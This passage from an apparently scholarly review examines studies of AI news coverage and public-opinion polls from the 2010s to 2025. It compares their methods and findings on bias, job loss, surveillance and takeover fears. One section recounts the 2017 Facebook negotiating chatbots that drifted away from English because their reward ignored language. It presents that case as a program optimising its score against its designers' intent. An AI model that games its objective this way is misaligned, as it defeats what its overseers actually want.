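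The share of articles that mentioned ethics rose from 8.1% in 2017 (about 10 of 123) to 26.8% in 2018 (about 38 of 142). Chance alone is very unlikely to explain this rise. *Gender Shades* and the Uber crash both came early in 2018, but Chuan and colleagues did not report which events had prompted the articles. Most of the articles that mentioned ethics raised a general question about privacy or misuse in the headline, the opening or the last paragraph and did not pursue it.

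Ouchchy, Coin and Dubljević studied how the media portrayed the ethics of AI. In *AI in the headlines* (2020), they judged the coverage fairly realistic and practical in focus, but shallow.

The coders also rated, on a three-point scale, how specifically each article described a risk or benefit. Articles were more specific about misuse, ethical problems, lost jobs, privacy and technical shortcomings than about any of the benefits. They were vaguer about threats to human existence, runaway machines and unforeseeable dangers. This may be due more to the subject than to the reporters, since a journalist writing about lost jobs can name a factory and a number of workers but has no such details for a catastrophe that has not happened.

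British coverage was even more commercial. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* summarises a 2018 study in which J. Scott Brennen and two colleagues examined eight months of reporting by six mainstream outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives. The products ranged from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots and brain preservation. Journalists rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to the problem a company said it would solve.

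Brennen and his colleagues also found a political divide in British coverage. Right-leaning outlets emphasised economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones emphasised ethics, including discrimination, algorithmic bias and privacy.

### Counting words for bias

Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, used software to examine 3,098 articles published between January 2010 and May 2021 in the New York Times, the Guardian and the technology publications Wired and Gizmodo. They searched for references to risk using lists of words, which included "discrimination", "racism" and "sexism" as signs of data bias and "privacy" as a sign of surveillance.

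| Risk | Articles with a reference | Share of all 3,098 |
|---|---|---|
| Data bias | 931 | 30.1% |
| Surveillance | 756 | 24.4% |
| Cybercrime and cyberwar | 621 | 20.0% |
| Information disorder, such as fake news | 279 | 9.0% |

A chart in the paper shows a much higher figure for bias, 56.2%, apparently because it excludes articles that mention none of the four risks. But excluding those articles from the counts above gives only 52.9%.

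A word list can overcount because it matches words regardless of what the writer is saying. If a newspaper printed a company's claim that its hiring software would end discrimination, Nguyen and Hekman's method could record this as a reference to the risk of bias. Chuan and colleagues would have recorded it as a benefit, because their list of benefits included reducing human bias.

Bias words appeared in 61 of the 110 articles about AI weapons, more often than in articles on any other subject except governance. In the law of war, "discrimination" means telling soldiers from civilians, so some of these articles may have been about whether a drone could pick out a lawful target rather than about racism or sexism.

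Word lists can also undercount, since an article about police arresting a man after a false face match might use none of the listed words. Nguyen and Hekman had two people check 210 articles by hand, and reported that the checkers had 90% agreement with the software on subjects and about the same on risks. That agreement is less reassuring if the checkers only looked for the same words instead of judging what each article meant.

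The Guardian supplied 1,249 of the articles, and Nguyen and Hekman describe both it and the New York Times as left-leaning. If left-leaning papers elsewhere resembled those in Brennen's British study, the sample would contain more coverage of bias than the press as a whole did.

Bias was also the most frequent of only four risks. The lists had no category for lost jobs, fatal crashes or human extinction, so the ranking cannot show whether readers heard more about biased algorithms than about any of these.

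The changes over time are harder to attribute to the choice of word lists or outlets, since both stayed the same. The number of articles about governing AI rose from 2 in 2012 to 84 in 2019. References to all four risks increased, and the tone became more negative. The two general newspapers were somewhat more negative on average than Wired and Gizmodo.

A few specialists also produced a large share of the coverage. Nguyen and Hekman counted 1,098 authors, but Cade Metz alone wrote close to 200 articles for Wired and the New York Times. As a result, one reporter's growing interest in bias can look like a change across the press.

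### Algorithms now, robots later

In *Robots vs algorithmes*, a French-language study of critical coverage in British and American newspapers, Crépel and Cardon (2022) collected 29,342 articles about AI and algorithms from 47 general newspapers between 2015 and 2019. The annual number of articles grew by 163% over those years, while coverage of art, culture, the economy and technology in general stayed fairly steady.

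To find the critical articles, the researchers labelled 2,000 headlines by hand and trained a program to sort the rest. A headline counted as critical if it said something negative about a particular kind of machine or software. "Robots put jobs at risk" qualified, but "AI to create more than 7m jobs" did not. Using the program and manual checks, they identified 2,091 critical articles, 7.1% of the total. That share stayed fairly stable, so the number of critical articles increased at roughly the same rate as the rest.

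The researchers then mapped the vocabulary of the critical articles. Software linked two terms whenever they appeared in the same sentence, placed closely linked terms near each other, and sorted them into 23 clusters. Five clusters accounted for three-quarters of the critical articles:

| Cluster | Share of critical articles | A typical subject |
|---|---|---|
| Web algorithms | 22% | YouTube recommending extreme videos |
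| Future of AI | 18% | Machines that surpass or destroy humanity |
| Job automation | 14% | Robots taking a third of British jobs |
| Killer robots | 11% | Scientists calling for a ban on autonomous weapons |
| Facial recognition | 10% | China monitoring Uighur Muslims |

The two largest clusters, everyday software and independent machines, lay at opposite ends of the map. Crépel and Cardon found that journalists wrote about them in very different ways.

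Articles at the robot end of the spectrum used verbs such as "destroy", "enslave" and "replace". The victims were usually "humans" or "humankind", and sometimes workers or soldiers. The writers looked decades ahead, with phrases like "the next 50 years" and "this century". Elon Musk was the most prominent person in these articles, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom also appeared.

Articles about algorithms used the words "filter", "censor", "track" and "discriminate". They described harm to particular groups, such as women, children, Black patients or Facebook users. They referred to "this week" and "recent months", and mentioned companies, regulators, civil-liberties groups, Mark Zuckerberg and Donald Trump.

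Crépel and Cardon call the robot articles prophecy and the algorithm articles criticism. In their view, critical articles identify someone responsible and a remedy politicians could adopt, while prophetic articles announce a fate that nobody can do much about. The two groups clearly differ in vocabulary, but the claim about prophecy goes too far. "Ban", "petition" and "human oversight" were all common terms in the robot articles, and a ban on autonomous weapons is a political remedy.

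Present and future concerns also overlap more than the labels imply. Self-driving cars, Tesla and Uber are all in the robot half of the map, although both companies' cars had already been involved in deaths. Lost jobs were partly a present complaint too.

The robot half contained 53% of the critical articles and the algorithm half 47%. Crépel and Cardon deliberately divided the map into halves with similar numbers of articles, so this split does not show that newspapers gave the two subjects equal attention. The sizes of the clusters are better evidence, because the software that found them was not set to balance them.

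The failures with the best evidence behind them seem to have received little critical coverage. Policing and court algorithms, the subject of ProPublica's investigation, formed one cluster of articles, and health algorithms formed another. Each cluster contained between 1% and 4% of the critical articles, or about 20 to 85 articles over five years across 47 newspapers. The cluster for sex robots fell in the same range. The true number of articles about court and health algorithms was certainly higher, because articles with neutral headlines were not counted. Crépel and Cardon did not claim that their collection was representative.

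The subjects also changed over time. Critical articles about killer robots, self-driving cars and court algorithms peaked in 2017 and 2018 and declined in 2019, when those about face recognition and deepfakes (realistic faked videos) increased. The "Future of AI" cluster was steadier, perhaps because speculative dangers can become news without a new event.

### Whom reporters quoted

In the American sample, 64.7% of the articles cited someone from business, 29.1% a scientist and 23.6% an expert from outside science, such as an ethicist. In Britain, 33% of the sources came from industry and 17% from academia. Industry sources outnumbered government sources by about six to one.

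Part of the gap between these figures comes from how they were counted. The American figure is the share of articles with at least one business source, whereas the British figure is the share of all sources that came from business. An article that quotes one executive and two professors would count towards the American figure, but only one of its three sources would count as business in the British one. The Reuters Institute summary itself describes the 33% as a share of articles, which obscures this difference.

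An academic source may also work for a company. Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, looked for such ties among prominent researchers. They used Google Scholar to find the 150 most-cited university AI specialists in each of Britain and the United States, then counted how often each was named in AI stories in 34 British and 80 American outlets up to September 2019.

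| | Britain | United States | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholars with industry ties | 20 of 150 | 29 of 150 | 16% |
| Their share of academic citations | 15.0% | 19.3% | 18.3% |
| Their share of news mentions | 56.6% | 71.9% | 64.8% |

These shares imply that a scholar with industry ties received, on average, about nine times as many mentions as one without. In the researchers' statistical model, which adjusted for citations, field, gender and career length, the ratio was 34.6 in Britain and 20.6 in the United States. They warned that the model was very uncertain, so the simpler figure is probably the better guide.

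Even that average poorly describes the typical industry scholar, because twelve of the 300 researchers received 64.1% of all the mentions. Nine of those twelve had strong industry ties. More than half of the 300 did not appear in the news at all. The study found no significant relationship between researchers' academic citation counts and how often journalists mentioned them.

Brennen and colleagues gave several reasons why reporters favoured the same few people. Big companies have large publicity departments, and one British technology journalist estimated receiving at least one email a day that mentioned AI. Reporters under pressure return to people who quickly give usable quotes. Some also take quotes from press releases or other outlets' articles, so a researcher quoted in one story is soon quoted in several.

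Some people may also have gained industry ties because they were already famous. Technology companies had been hiring prominent academics, sometimes letting them keep part of their university posts. The researchers recorded ties and total mentions, so their data cannot show whether the ties or the press attention came first.

A tie to a company also does not show what a person told reporters. Kate Crawford was working at Microsoft when she wrote one of the best-known attacks on biased AI. Selecting people by citations and computing specialities would have missed many critics from law or the social sciences. The study is good evidence that companies had privileged access to the news, but it does not establish that this access kept present-day harms out of the coverage.

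The press also quoted celebrities who warned about superintelligence. In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2018) traced their statements through the press from 2014 to 2018 and into government documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Galanos uses the term "expanding experts" for people with undoubted expertise in one field who speak publicly about another, and argues that AI specialists were largely absent from the debate.

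Musk alone appeared in 12% of the articles in the British study, though he also ran a company that sold cars with driver assistance, so some of those articles may not have been about his warnings. Specialists were not entirely absent, however. Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, signed a warning with Stephen Hawking and two others in the Independent on 1 May 2014, according to a University of Nottingham blog. A headline that named only Hawking would have made the warning look less expert than it was.

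The 2016 White House report discussed superintelligence but advised that it should have little effect on government policy.

### The chatbots that Facebook did not shut down in a panic

In the summer of 2017, newspapers and websites around the world reported that Facebook had switched off two chatbots because they had invented a secret language. According to one headline, the company's engineers panicked and pulled the plug. A British tabloid quoted a robotics professor who said that similar technology could be lethal in military robots.

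Facebook's researchers wanted programs that could bargain with people, and had described the experiment in a paper that June. Two programs had to divide a small collection of books, hats and balls. Each had private point values for the objects, and both scored nothing if they failed to agree. The programs first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then improved by practising.

When two programs practised together and both were free to change, they drifted into strings such as "balls have zero to me to me to me", because the training rewarded good bargains but did not require good English. These strings may have helped the programs bargain, but they were no use for talking to a person. The researchers dealt with this by keeping one program fixed, so that the other had to keep practising with a partner that used ordinary English.

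"Deal or No Deal?", a 2017 Facebook paper on programs that negotiate, briefly mentioned that the programs had drifted away from human language. In mid-July the magazine Fast Company published an article about programs inventing their own languages, and over the next two weeks other outlets reported an adjustment to the experiment as an emergency. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible". He said that changing the settings of an experiment is not the same as shutting down an AI, and that researchers had studied programs that develop their own codes for decades. Gizmodo and others published corrections.

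The story involved a real narrow-AI failure. The programs optimized for the score they were given at the expense of what their designers wanted, much as the hospital program audited by Obermeyer and colleagues predicted spending when the hospital wanted to find illness. Most coverage missed this and described machines plotting in secret.

It also exposes a weakness of content analysis. A coder following the rules would have correctly recorded many of these articles as describing a threat from AI, so a count of threats can rise simply because outlets repeat one another's mistakes. None of the large studies checked the articles against the events they described.

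### Whether the studies conflict

The researchers counted different things, which helps explain why their results seem hard to reconcile. One team found risks in nearly half of all articles, another found criticism in about one in fourteen, and a third found that most coverage promoted products.

| Study | Material | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and Horvitz | Paragraphs from 30 years of the New York Times | Hopes and fears from a fixed list | Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one |
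| Chuan and colleagues | 399 articles, five US newspapers, 2009–2018 | Any mention of a risk | 47.6% of articles |
| Reuters Institute | Eight months of six UK outlets | The article's focus | Nearly 60% on industry products and initiatives |
| Nguyen and Hekman | 3,098 articles, four outlets, 2010–2021 | Words linked to bias | 30.1% of articles |
| Crépel and Cardon | 29,342 articles, 47 newspapers, 2015–2019 | Negative headlines about AI | 7.1% of articles |

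Suppose a newspaper publishes an article headed "New smart speaker goes on sale", which describes the product for ten paragraphs and mentions in the last one that some people worry about privacy. Chuan's students would record a risk. Nguyen and Hekman's software would record surveillance. Crépel and Cardon's program would classify the article as uncritical, and Brennen's team would classify it as a story about an industry product. All four would have followed their rules correctly, but their results for a thousand such articles would be very different.

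Such articles, which covered a product but also mentioned a concern about it, would explain most of the apparent contradiction. They fit Chuan and colleagues' remark that most articles raised ethical concerns in passing. They would also explain how critics of AI could feel ignored while companies felt that the press was hostile.

The studies disagree more seriously about bias. It was the leading risk in Nguyen and Hekman's study but not among the top three in Chuan and colleagues', and Fast and Horvitz had no category for it. Part of the difference arises because two of Chuan's top three risks, lost jobs and technical shortcomings, were not among Nguyen and Hekman's four. The dates also contribute, since Chuan's sample ended in September 2018, before Amazon's hiring tool and the hospital audit became news, while Nguyen and Hekman's ran until May 2021 and included the arguments about face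 recognition after George Floyd's murder. The Guardian's large share may account for some of the rest.

The studies agree much more about how coverage changed. Coverage of AI grew quickly after the middle of the decade, and a larger share of it dealt with ethics, bias and regulation towards the decade's end. People who followed the news closely in 2019 would have had many chances to learn that narrow AI was hurting people, but those who only glanced at headlines would mostly have seen stories about new products, and occasionally one about Facebook's feed or AI ending the world.

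All these studies count articles, so a short item on an inside page counts the same as a front-page investigation. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* would be one article in any of these samples, although lawyers, academics and other reporters were still citing it years later. The studies also leave out television, and most cover only Britain and the United States.

### Coverage since then

*From ChatGPT to crime* (Barassi, Scharenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a later analysis of how journalists wrote about AI's mistakes, covering more than 500 articles published in France, Germany and Britain between February 2020 and February 2022. Articles about technologies for profiling people tended to dwell on what machines could do that humans could not, with little or no discussion of possible errors. Even articles that expressed anxiety about the technology often treated it as almost magical.

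When journalists did report errors, they often presented AI as a disappointment that had failed to understand people. British reporters frequently traced the errors to wider problems such as systemic racism. Journalists took errors in policing more seriously than those in most other fields and often called for human oversight. In health, most articles attributed errors to the lack of a human touch, and few examined how the software had malfunctioned. The 2019 hospital audit had given reporters an example of how to do this.

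Barassi and colleagues chose articles about errors and profiling, so their results cannot show whether such articles had become a larger part of AI news. The results do suggest that the awe Crépel and Cardon found in stories about future robots had spread to stories about software already in use.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2025) compares coverage in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, using 5,846 articles from heavily visited English-language news sites. After the release, media attention to AI rose tenfold, experts and political leaders became more prominent, and journalists associated AI more closely with danger.

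The greater role for politicians differs clearly from the British coverage of 2018, in which government supplied few of the sources. The rise in talk of danger is harder to compare with the older figures, because Ryazanov and colleagues analysed how sentences described AI, whereas Chuan used a list of risks and Crépel and Cardon used a test for headlines. A before-and-after comparison also cannot show that ChatGPT alone caused the change, because the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in March 2023, well within the second six months, calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems, and the letter itself became a large news story.

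## What polls found

People's answers to polls about AI depended heavily on what the pollsters described. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of polls that asked about AI in general, found that people mainly worried about lost jobs, invasions of privacy and loss of control. When pollsters described a particular program that scores people, most Americans objected to it, though seldom for the reason that campaigners gave.

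### Four programs that judge people

The poll most relevant to present-day harms did not use the words "artificial intelligence" in its questions. *Public Attitudes Toward Computer Algorithms* (Smith, 2018) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 4,594 American adults, conducted online between 29 May and 11 June 2018. Pew had recruited its panel by dialling random telephone numbers, and it gave tablets to members without internet access. Of the panel members in this round, 84% responded, but the response rate falls to 2.4% when it includes everyone who had refused to join the panel or had since left it. Pew weighted the answers to match the population by age, education, race and other traits, but people who agree to join a panel may differ from the population in ways that weighting does not correct.

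Pew first asked people which of two statements came closer to their view. Fifty-eight per cent chose "Computer programs will always reflect the biases of the people who designed them", and 40% chose the other, that programs can make decisions without human bias. Sixty-three per cent of people over 50 chose the first statement, compared with 48% of people under 30.

The more popular statement attributes bias to the designers' own prejudices, so its popularity may not reflect agreement with the critics of biased algorithms. Neither statement would have seemed quite right to someone who knew that Amazon's hiring models had learned their bias from old résumés.

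Pew then described four kinds of program, all based on systems already in use. Each person read about two of them, so roughly 2,300 people judged each one. They said whether it would be fair to the people it scored, whether it would be effective, and whether it was acceptable to use. Pew also asked them to explain the last answer in their own words and sorted the explanations into categories.

| Program | Fair | Effective | Not acceptable | Commonest objection among those who rejected it |
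|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance score based on online habits and purchases | 32% | 54% | 68% | It violates privacy (26%) |
| Computer analysis of videotaped job interviews | 33% | 39% | 67% | It would not work (20%) |
| Automated résumé screening | 43% | 47% | 57% | It takes the human element out of hiring (36%) |
| Risk score for prisoners seeking parole | 50% | 49% | 56% | Every individual or case is different (26%) |

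The finance score stands out because most people thought it would work but still rejected it. Their most common complaint was that companies had no right to collect the information, so making the score more accurate would not have satisfied them.

The parole score is the most similar of the four to COMPAS, which Florida judges saw before trial. Among those who rejected it, 26% wrote that individuals and circumstances differ, and another 25% wrote that people can change or that the program might have outdated information. Twelve per cent wanted a human involved. Only 9% mentioned unfairness, bias or profiling, although Pew had asked them all about biased programs earlier in the same survey.

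A 46-year-old woman told Pew Research Center that "you're determining a person's future based on another person's choices". Her objection applies to any score based on other people's records, even if its error rates are equal across races.

The 9% probably understates how many people cared about bias. People filling in a text box online tend to write their first thought, and a fifth of those who rejected the score wrote nothing. On a separate question, about half of respondents called the parole score unfair, but many of them may have meant that it is unfair to judge a prisoner by what other prisoners did, which is a different complaint from racial bias.

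Some people also supported the parole score because they thought it would reduce bias. An 81-year-old man argued that more objective criteria would probably make many Black prisoners eligible for parole. Of those who found the score acceptable, 10% said it would be fair or unbiased. They made up about 4% of everyone who read about the score, compared with about 5% who rejected it as biased or unfair.

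Sixty-one per cent of Black respondents thought the parole score would be unfair to prisoners, compared with 49% of white and 38% of Hispanic respondents. But 45% of Black and 47% of Hispanic respondents thought the finance score would be fair, compared with only 25% of white respondents. A general distrust of algorithms among Black Americans cannot explain both results. The first might reflect news about COMPAS or experience of the police and courts, but Pew did not ask respondents about either influence. The second may reflect a hope that a new kind of score would treat people better than ordinary credit scores had.

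Pew did not ask whether parole boards and human recruiters were fair or acceptable, so the 56% who rejected the parole score did not necessarily prefer a parole board's judgement to a computer's. Some supporters made the comparison unprompted, including a 42-year-old man who thought letting people decide was "far more flawed".

Pew asked questions about social media that relate to fears of manipulation. Among users, 75% would accept a site using their data to recommend local events, 52% to show them advertisements, and 37% to show them messages from political campaigns. Eighty-two per cent thought it unacceptable for a site to remind only some of its users to vote. Seventy-one per cent said they at least sometimes saw posts that made them angry, but recommendation software was not necessarily responsible, since people would also see such posts in feeds that showed everything their friends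 wrote.

### Thirteen problems on one scale

Pew's four programs all involve judging people, so its poll cannot show how worries about such programs compared with worries about hackers or runaway machines. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, covered a much wider range of problems. They asked 2,000 American adults about 13 problems, including both present-day harms and speculative dangers. The polling firm YouGov ran the survey online from 6 to 14 June 2018.

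Each person saw five of the 13 problems, chosen at random and in random order, so between 738 and 807 people rated each one. This kept the questionnaire short, but it meant that nobody compared all 13. Because the selection was random, the people who rated surveillance, for example, differed only by chance from those who rated self-driving cars, so differences between the averages mostly reflect the problems themselves.

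People read a short description of each problem and answered three questions. The first two asked how likely the problem was to affect large numbers of people within ten years, first in the United States and then around the world. The seven possible answers ran from "very unlikely", meaning less than a 5% chance, to "very likely", meaning more than 95%. Zhang and Dafoe converted each answer to a number near the middle of its range, so "40–60%" became 50%. The third asked how important it was for technology companies and governments to manage the problem carefully, on the same 0-to-3 scale as the later survey of machine-learning researchers.

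The problems fell into three groups by their likelihood in the United States. The averages here leave out people who answered "I don't know".

| Average likelihood | Problems |
|---|---|
| 67% to 70% | Surveillance, digital manipulation (such as fake news spread by bots), data privacy, cyberattacks |
| 60% to 63% | Job losses, self-driving car safety, AI that acts against human values, a US–China arms race, faulty medical diagnosis, hiring bias |
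| 54% to 55% | Criminal justice bias, critical system failures, autonomous weapons |

Respondents rated the 13 problems as about equally important. Every average lay between "somewhat important" and "very important", with most around 2.5 or 2.6. Ratings varied far more with age than from problem to problem. About 85% of people over 73 called each problem very important, compared with 40% of those under 38. People with computer science or engineering degrees rated all 13 as less important than other people did.

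The public rated bias in criminal justice about as important as most other problems, but near the bottom for likelihood. Machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2019 placed it among their five most important issues. Since the researchers' result was for importance, the public's low likelihood rating doesn't show that it cared less about the issue than experts did.

A respondent could have been certain that risk scores were biased and still have given that low rating. The question was about "large numbers of people", and far more Americans have data that a company might leak than will ever appear before a judge.

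The descriptions may also have lowered the rating. In both items on bias, people read that AI could make less biased decisions than humans before they read that biased data could lead to discrimination. The surveillance item included no benefit. The published text of the criminal justice item contains the phrase "less biased hiring decisions", apparently left over by mistake from the hiring item.

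In a 2020 talk, Zhang pointed out that the four top-ranked problems were all prominent in the news. A few months before the survey, reporters had revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users for political campaigns. News coverage probably explains part of the ranking but can't explain all of it, because self-driving cars ranked only in the middle group even though an Uber test car had killed Elaine Herzberg less than three months before the survey.

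### A disaster that people rated as less important

Respondents rated AI acting against human values as a more important issue than critical AI system failures, a result that puzzled Zhang and Dafoe. The item on human values gave the example of machines "physically harming people", while the item on system failures described AI accidents in the military or in power grids, highways and hospitals that could cause "10 percent or more of all humans to die".

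Zhang and Dafoe (2020), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that people had discounted the disaster because they thought it improbable. On this reading, people rate a problem's importance by both how bad it would be and how likely it is, which is a sensible way to set priorities. A low rating for a catastrophe would therefore not show that they were indifferent to it.

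The respondents' estimates do not fit this reading well. They put the likelihood of critical system failures at about 54% and of AI acting against human values at about 60%. If they had multiplied harm by probability, such a small gap could not have outweighed such a large difference in deaths. Either they thought the disaster was much less likely than they said, or many of them did not take in the last line of a long description.

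The order of the 13 AI problems is more trustworthy than the probabilities people gave them. At the start of the survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked about 15 global risks, such as extreme weather and weapons of mass destruction, each of which would seriously harm at least a tenth of the world's population. The average answers implied that about eight of the 15 would happen within ten years. Zhang and Dafoe suspected that people had favoured the middle of the scale. They warned against taking the percentages literally, and the same warning applies to the answers about AI.

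Respondents ranked harmful consequences of AI near the bottom of the 15 global risks in both likelihood and impact. They were more pessimistic about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform the typical person at almost all economically relevant tasks. Zhang and Dafoe, of the Center for the Governance of AI, reported that 34% expected it to be bad for humanity and 26% expected it to be good. The 34% includes 12% who chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible human extinction. The two results are compatible, since the question about global risks covered only the next ten years and a person might expect the worst effects later. People may also find a hypothetical, highly capable machine more alarming than the word "AI".

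### Robots in Europe and Britain

European pollsters were more likely to ask about robots. Interviewers for the Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, questioned nearly 30,000 people face to face in 28 countries in March 2017, according to Innovators Magazine's *Robots prove popular with Europeans*. Sixty-eight per cent agreed that robots and AI are good for society because they help people do their jobs or carry out tasks at home. Eighty-eight per cent agreed that these technologies "require careful management", and 72 per cent agreed that they steal people's jobs.

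The Eurobarometer's widely quoted finding that 88% of respondents agreed robots and AI need careful management is weak evidence about attitudes to AI in particular. Zhang and Dafoe randomly assigned their American respondents one of three versions of the statement. Agreement was 84% when it mentioned only AI, 82% when it mentioned only robots, and 82% when it mentioned both, differences small enough to be due to chance. In earlier Eurobarometers that asked about robots alone, agreement was 91% in 2012 and 89% in 2014, according to Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU but declining*. Few people would deny that a powerful technology needs careful management, so the statement mainly measures general caution and doesn't show whether respondents were thinking of factory robots or credit scores.

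*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) surveyed 1,078 people in the United Kingdom through an online panel. It first asked those who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 42% plausibly described it as computers performing tasks such as learning or making decisions. A quarter mentioned robots. Nearly 8% expressed anxiety, whether or not they also explained the term, some with a single word such as "creepy".

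The researchers then gave everyone a definition of AI and showed them eight statements about what it might do. People rated how they felt about each statement, from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and how likely it was to come true, on a similar scale. The percentages count only scores from 1 to 3 or from 8 to 10.

| AI might ... | Concerned | Excited | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make daily life easier by doing more tasks | 13% | 29% | 48% |
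| Strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Make people over-reliant on machines and replace humans in jobs, relationships and socialising | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Enable computers to become more powerful than people | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Help people live forever | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Become the perfect friend | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Please people so well that they prefer it to human company | 51% | 8% | 18% |
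| Turn human bodies into something more like machines | 38% | 8% | 12% |

Concern exceeded excitement for six of the eight scenarios, including two the researchers had intended as hopes, smarter weapons and AI as the perfect friend. Half of respondents were concerned that people would prefer AI to human company, though fewer than a fifth thought it likely.

The statements came from an earlier study of hopes and fears in stories about intelligent machines, and they mostly describe imagined AI. None is about a biased score, a crash, a false accusation or a loss of privacy. The survey therefore shows that many British people found a machine takeover worrying, but not whether it worried them more than present-day harms did. The statement about over-reliance, which tied for the most concern, also combined lost jobs with lost relationships. Cave and colleagues admitted this was an oversight.

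They suggested that people who picture AI as a robot might worry about armed machines instead of biased algorithms. Their survey did not test this, but a Royal Society survey from the same period gives it some support. *Self-driving cars or predictive policing* (Rodriguez, 2017) reports that British people were more frightened of AI in household devices and self-driving cars than of AI that predicts crime or diagnoses disease. This ranking may also be reasonable, since anyone can be hit by a car and most people do not expect police attention.

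### What an answer about AI measures

Most respondents knew little about AI. In a British government survey of 2,467 people in April 2019, 63% said they knew something about AI, but only 12% said they knew a lot (BEIS, *AI PR survey*). Fewer than half of the Europeans surveyed in 2017 had heard, read or seen anything about AI in the previous year. Most people in the United States had seen a film about AI, however. Kelley and colleagues cite a 2016 CBS News poll in which only 19% of people had seen none of the AI films on a list that included *The Terminator*.

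To test what Americans thought counted as AI, Zhang and Dafoe asked 493 people which of ten products used it, deliberately without defining the term. All ten products used AI.

| Product | Share who thought it used AI |
|---|---|
| Social robots | 64% |
| Virtual assistants such as Siri | 63% |
| Driverless cars and trucks | 56% |
| Facebook photo tagging | 36% |
| Google Search | 36% |
| Google Translate | 29% |
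| Netflix or Amazon recommendations | 28% |

Some respondents were probably careless, because only 68% of a separate group asked about robotics ticked industrial robots. But carelessness would affect every product, and recommendations still came far below talking assistants. Most people angry about what a feed had shown them would not have counted that as a complaint about AI. It is hard to know what a person pictures on hearing "robot" or "AI", so *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, a questionnaire that researchers published in 2020, asks about particular uses. The paper makes this point about an older questionnaire on fear of robots.

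Describing a system before asking about it gives respondents the same thing to think about, as Pew's paragraph on parole scores did. But many of them were probably hearing of such scores for the first time, so the 56% measures how people reacted when told about parole scores, not how many Americans were already worried about them.

How a survey describes AI can also affect the answers. Before asking whether people supported the development of AI, Zhang and Dafoe showed each person five uses drawn from a list of 14. Most of the 14 were helpful or harmless, such as blocking spam, translating languages and diagnosing skin cancer. Forty-one per cent supported developing AI and 22% opposed it. In the same month, Pew described programs that decide whether someone gets a loan, a job or parole, and found majorities against all of them. Americans could easily have held both opinions. Neither Pew nor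 Zhang and Dafoe asked the same question with and without its description, so their results don't show how much the descriptions affected the answers.

The answers a poll offers can also affect its results. Zhang and Dafoe let people say they neither supported nor opposed AI, or did not know, and 37% or 38% did so. Pew offered only "acceptable" and "not acceptable", and no more than 2% left the question blank. Some of Pew's majorities, especially the 56% and 57%, might have fallen below half if people could have said they had no opinion.

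Results varied widely on questions about extinction. In a 2016 poll by the British Science Association, 36% agreed that AI threatens humanity's long-term survival, according to Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016). In Cave and colleagues' survey, 45% were concerned about computers becoming more powerful than people. In Zhang and Dafoe's, 12% expected an extremely bad outcome. The surveys differed in country and year, and they also asked different kinds of questions. It takes less conviction to agree that something is a threat than to pick the worst of several predictions, and a person can be concerned about an event without expecting it.

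Pew's 56% on parole scores and Zhang and Dafoe's 12% on extinction cannot be used to compare how worried Americans were about each, because Pew asked whether a practice was acceptable, while Zhang and Dafoe asked people to predict an outcome. The best direct comparison is between items on Zhang and Dafoe's list, where respondents rated criminal justice bias and catastrophic system failure almost the same.

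### Opinion in 2025 and 2026

Europe is the best place to look for changes in opinion because the European Commission has repeated several of its survey questions. The Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025) reports a survey of 26,415 people in the 27 member states in April and May 2024. The figures for 2012 and 2014 cover only robots, while the later ones cover robots and AI together.

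| Share who agreed | 2012 | 2014 | 2017 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They are good for society because they help people | 76% | 72% | 68% | 63% |
| They require careful management | 91% | 89% | 88% | 84% |
| They steal people's jobs | 70% | 70% | 72% | 66% |

The belief that robots and AI are good for society has declined steadily. Yet fear of job losses was lower in 2024 than in 2017, even though ChatGPT had been available for more than a year. In Germany, the share who agreed that robots and AI steal jobs fell by 18 percentage points. The reason is unclear from the survey, but people may have been thinking of their own jobs, which most of them still had.

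In the 2024 survey, 57% of Europeans took a negative view of using digital technologies, including AI, to select job applicants, and 78% took a negative view of using them to dismiss workers automatically. But 67% were positive about using them to improve workers' safety. In 2018, 57% of Americans rejected automated résumé screening, but the matching figures don't show that opinion was stable, because the questions differed. The Commission asked Europeans how positively or negatively they saw a broad group of technologies, while Pew asked Americans whether one program was acceptable.

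The longest comparable series of US polls began in 2021, too late to cover the 2010s. In it, Pew asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in June 2025. The question does not cover the reasons for their concern, so the rise could come from worries about chatbots, job losses, biased decisions or an AI takeover.

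The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025), a report on a British survey, criticises most research on public attitudes for treating AI as a single thing instead of examining particular uses. It also notes that some uses raise special concerns among people on low incomes, people from ethnic minorities and those with few digital skills. Pew found that opinions of the parole and finance scores differed by race in opposite directions, an early example of group differences that an overall average can hide.

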